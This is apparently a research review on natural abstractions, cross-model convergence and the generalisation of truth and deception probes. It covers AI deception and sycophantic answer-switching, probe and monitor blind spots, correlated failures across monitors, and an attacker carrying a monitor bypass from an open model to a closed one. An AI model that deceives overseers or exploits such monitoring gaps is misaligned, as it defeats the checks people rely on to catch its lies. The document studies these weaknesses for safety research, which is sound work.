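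Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Hers must satisfy redundancy because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and either one would have to determine hers. If both have natural latents, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept, even if they represent it differently.

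### What the theorems leave open

The guarantee for Alice and Bob assumes that they make identical predictions about the two observations. Two real language models never make identical predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that models with very similar outputs can have quite different representations.

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same observations. Suppose two dancers are always on the same half of a stage. If X₁ and X₂ are their positions, the half is redundant information, because either position reveals it. But the observations could instead be the midpoint between the dancers and the distance between them. The distance reveals nothing about which half they are on, so that information is no longer redundant. It's hard to say what the right observations would be for a concept such as fairness.

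Even when one variable determines another, computing the second from the first may be impractical. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them with an ordinary computer. A safety researcher needs a concept that a simple probe can find, and these theorems don't guarantee that one can.

A given pair of observations may also have no natural latent, and a network may not learn one that exists. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that learners with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents. Yang and Park's synthetic world is a partial test of this. The cities' coordinates account for all the stated relations, and the map can be reconstructed from any large enough sample of them, so it is close to a natural latent. Yet most of their models, which were small, failed to use the map well enough to generalise.

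### Is convergence evidence for natural abstractions?

Wentworth and Lorell think there is already ample evidence of convergence. They cite Huh and colleagues' results, the success of merging networks, and the many concepts that researchers recognise inside models. They also argue from how quickly children learn words. If things differed in only 20 yes/no properties, there would be about a million kinds of thing, and more than 2^1,000,000 ways to divide them into dogs and non-dogs. A labelled example provides at most one bit, so ten examples can't single out the right division. A child who learns "dog" from ten examples must already strongly favour a few divisions.

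This is good evidence that people share a prior, but people also have the same kind of brain. Merging is weak evidence because it usually combines models fine-tuned from one checkpoint. The studies of separately trained models showed that image and language models agree on broad categories but much less on detail.

A more serious problem is that today's models learn from text, code and photographs that people made. English text already divides animals into dogs and wolves, so a model could learn this division from the text even if a learner without human data would divide animals differently. We would expect language models to agree whether their shared concepts come from the structure of the world or from human descriptions of it, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either explanation. Researchers could test the two explanations by training different learners on a simulated world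 with known natural latents and no human descriptions, then checking which concepts they form.

The cause may not matter much for a model trained on human text, since a concept copied from people is still a human concept. It matters more for systems that learn mainly by trial and error, because they may have no human descriptions to copy.

### The hopeful argument

*Alignment By Default* explains how natural abstractions could make alignment easier. A complete simulation of a person's molecules would contain the person's values, because it would predict everything the person does, but nobody would know where to find them. So Wentworth considers it harder to point to human values than to learn them. If values are part of a natural abstraction, a network trained only to predict should represent them in some simple form. Researchers might find this representation with interpretability tools,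 or fine-tuning might lead the model to use it.

Fine-tuning data is an imperfect guide to what people want because the raters who produce it make mistakes. Wentworth hopes that the data will be noisy enough to fit people's real values, so that the model uses the concept of those values it already has instead of learning exactly how the raters behave. Again, two rules fit the same data, and pretraining determines which one the model learns.

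The number of rating mistakes needed to overturn a preference from pretraining depends on how noisy the ratings are. Suppose pretraining favours "do what people value" over "do what raters approve" by 1,000 to 1, and that under either rule, 1% of ratings are wrong at random. Each time raters approve of something harmful, the odds shift towards the approval rule by a factor of 99, so two such examples make it the more probable rule. If 30% of ratings were wrong at random, it would take nine. More random noise therefore makes the preference last longer, but nine consistent mistakes are still few in a dataset of thousands.

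Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would have a simple representation of human values, and a 10–20% chance that fine-tuning would then use that representation, or roughly 10% overall. These are personal guesses, and he warns that every dataset good enough to identify human values may also reveal how the raters behave.

### Knowing what people value without pursuing it

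A model can represent human values without acting on them, just as a con artist may know exactly what a victim wants and still cheat them. To predict the characters in novels, a model has to represent both honesty and fraud, but this doesn't determine which it acts on. A model that turns malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code probably still represents what people value.

The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't predict which concept will become a model's goal. "Good" may be a natural concept, but "looks good to the person checking" may be one too, because both help predict what people say and do. *Alignment By Default* names deception as its most likely failure, in which training selects for systems that seem to do what people want.

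In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, for example, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked chat models questions in science and mathematics, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed to be an expert and stated an answer. Sometimes a model switched to the user's answer. A linear probe trained on such cases detected these switches almost perfectly, so the model's activations contained the information even though the model still gave the user's answer.

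They call these switches lies, which is debatable. Deferring to someone with a doctorate in the subject can be reasonable, and the model may have changed its estimate of the right answer. The result still shows that a model can encode a distinction people care about without behaving as they want.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar lies

Truth is probably one of the easier safety-relevant concepts to find, because people can label thousands of statements as true or false. Ying and colleagues tested how far a truth probe generalises within one model, mainly Llama 3.3 70B. They used five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. They also included sycophantic answers and an "expectation-inverted" dataset, in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that dataset, they counted true statements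 as lies because they violate the user's expectation.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen honest statement above a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New examples from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
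| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | About 0.28 |

The probes transferred well among the five truth types. A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one type of statement may miss the general one.

The joint probe doesn't prove that the datasets share a concept, though. Suppose true and false statements of fact differ only along the x-axis, and honest and sycophantic answers only along the y-axis. A probe for facts would be useless on sycophancy, but a probe that adds x and y would work on both datasets, even though the datasets have nothing in common. To tell whether a direction is general, researchers would have to leave one kind of lie out of the joint training and test the probe on it.

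Ying and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which probes carry over. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, they computed:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But the formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate with B's must do well too. Training B also requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so no one can use the measure for a kind of lie they haven't thought of.

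Training after pretraining made the problem worse. Probes trained on the four truth types other than ethics reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. So even if pretraining builds a fairly general representation of truth, developers can't assume that it survives later training.

Steering along a direction specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced its performance. As in the earlier comparisons of probing and steering directions, a direction that helps detect a property does not necessarily help control it.

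### Deception probes and misleading cues

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found a similar gap in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They trained small neural networks to detect lies from a model's reply, its word probabilities and up to all of its hidden layers. These detectors had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on new types.

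If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves with the same spread, a monitor that falsely flags 1% of honest replies would catch about 83% of lies at an AUROC of 0.99, but only about 4% at 0.67. For familiar lies, most of the benefit came from access to the last hidden layer. For new types of lies, adding more layers didn't always help, perhaps because they gave the probe more features specific to the lies in its training data.

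Some of the most impressive results may reflect superficial cues. In *Rift* (2026), a linear probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on lies about one domain, detected lies about two others perfectly. But every prompt for a lie began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

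Better training data can remove some of these cues. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes that scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks and found them fragile when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles raised the average AUROC on styles the probes had never seen to between 0.979 and 0.983, in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the original failures came from narrow training data rather than from the lack of a usable direction, although a new style is a smaller change than a new reason to lie.

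A truth probe may also detect the answer the model is about to give, as the first factuality probe of Lampinen and colleagues appears to have done on opposite day. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews work on what such probes learn. In fine-tuned models that answered untruthfully, probes on middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. Probes trained with correct labels in these situations recovered the truth almost as well as in ordinary ones, so a probe's failure doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

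Researchers also disagree about what a deception probe should detect. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, while deception is any attempt to mislead, even with a true statement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on role play and notes that some probes presented as deception detectors were effectively trained to detect lies. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the labels can also be wrong, because many models fine-tuned to lie don't believe the claims they deny. Detectors based on activations and word probabilities did much worse in later experiments on models whose beliefs researchers had verified.

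### Taking a probe to another model

In the studies of truth and lying above, researchers train a new probe for each model. To reuse a probe on another model, they would need to translate one model's activations into the other's, and a translation that is accurate overall could still lose the concept the probe detects. The usual method fits a linear map that minimises the total squared error. If a direction for deception accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations, a map could lose it completely and still reproduce 99.9% of the variation.

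Ying and colleagues found that the variation in the activations they studied was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions, in a space of 8,192. In ordinary text, topic and style probably vary much more than whether the model is deceiving anyone, so a high average similarity between two models is weak evidence that a deception probe will work in both. Researchers could reduce the risk of failure by including many honest and deceptive replies in the data used to fit the map, but then they may need almost as many labels as for a new probe.

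The match between models may also rest more on topic than on meaning. In the experiments where only one of three pairs of models could use translated activations, Cárdenas Piepereit also compared pairs of words within each model. Words related by topic were significantly more similar than chance at every layer tested in two of the four models. In the middle layers, where he translated between models, synonyms with different spellings passed the same test only in Mistral. He used only 12 pairs of each kind, so the negative results are tentative. But if a translation mostly preserves topic, it won't be enough for a probe that has to distinguish true from false statements about the same thing.

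### When every model fails in the same way

Shared structure can also make a safety system weaker. Suppose two monitors, built on different models, each miss 10% of lies. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same lie only 1% of the time. In general, when each misses a share p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%. The second monitor then catches less than half of the lies the first one misses, instead of nine-tenths. If the monitors always miss the same lies, the second adds nothing.

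Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transferred poorly to sycophancy in both Llama and Qwen models, and that the transfer was worse in chat models than in base ones. Two truth probes on models from different companies might therefore both miss the same false but flattering statement. An attacker could also exploit a shared weakness by finding a way past the monitor in an openly available model and then using it against a closed one.

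Mixing different methods may be safer than repeating one method on several models. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that the best overall detector on the Liars' Bench benchmark was a language model that read the transcript. This judge failed on lies that depended on the tested model's knowledge, because the transcript didn't reveal them. A probe has access to activations, which the judge lacks, but it may misinterpret a chain of reasoning that the judge can read. Developers could run both on the same set of known lies and count how many both miss before relying on either as a backup for the other.
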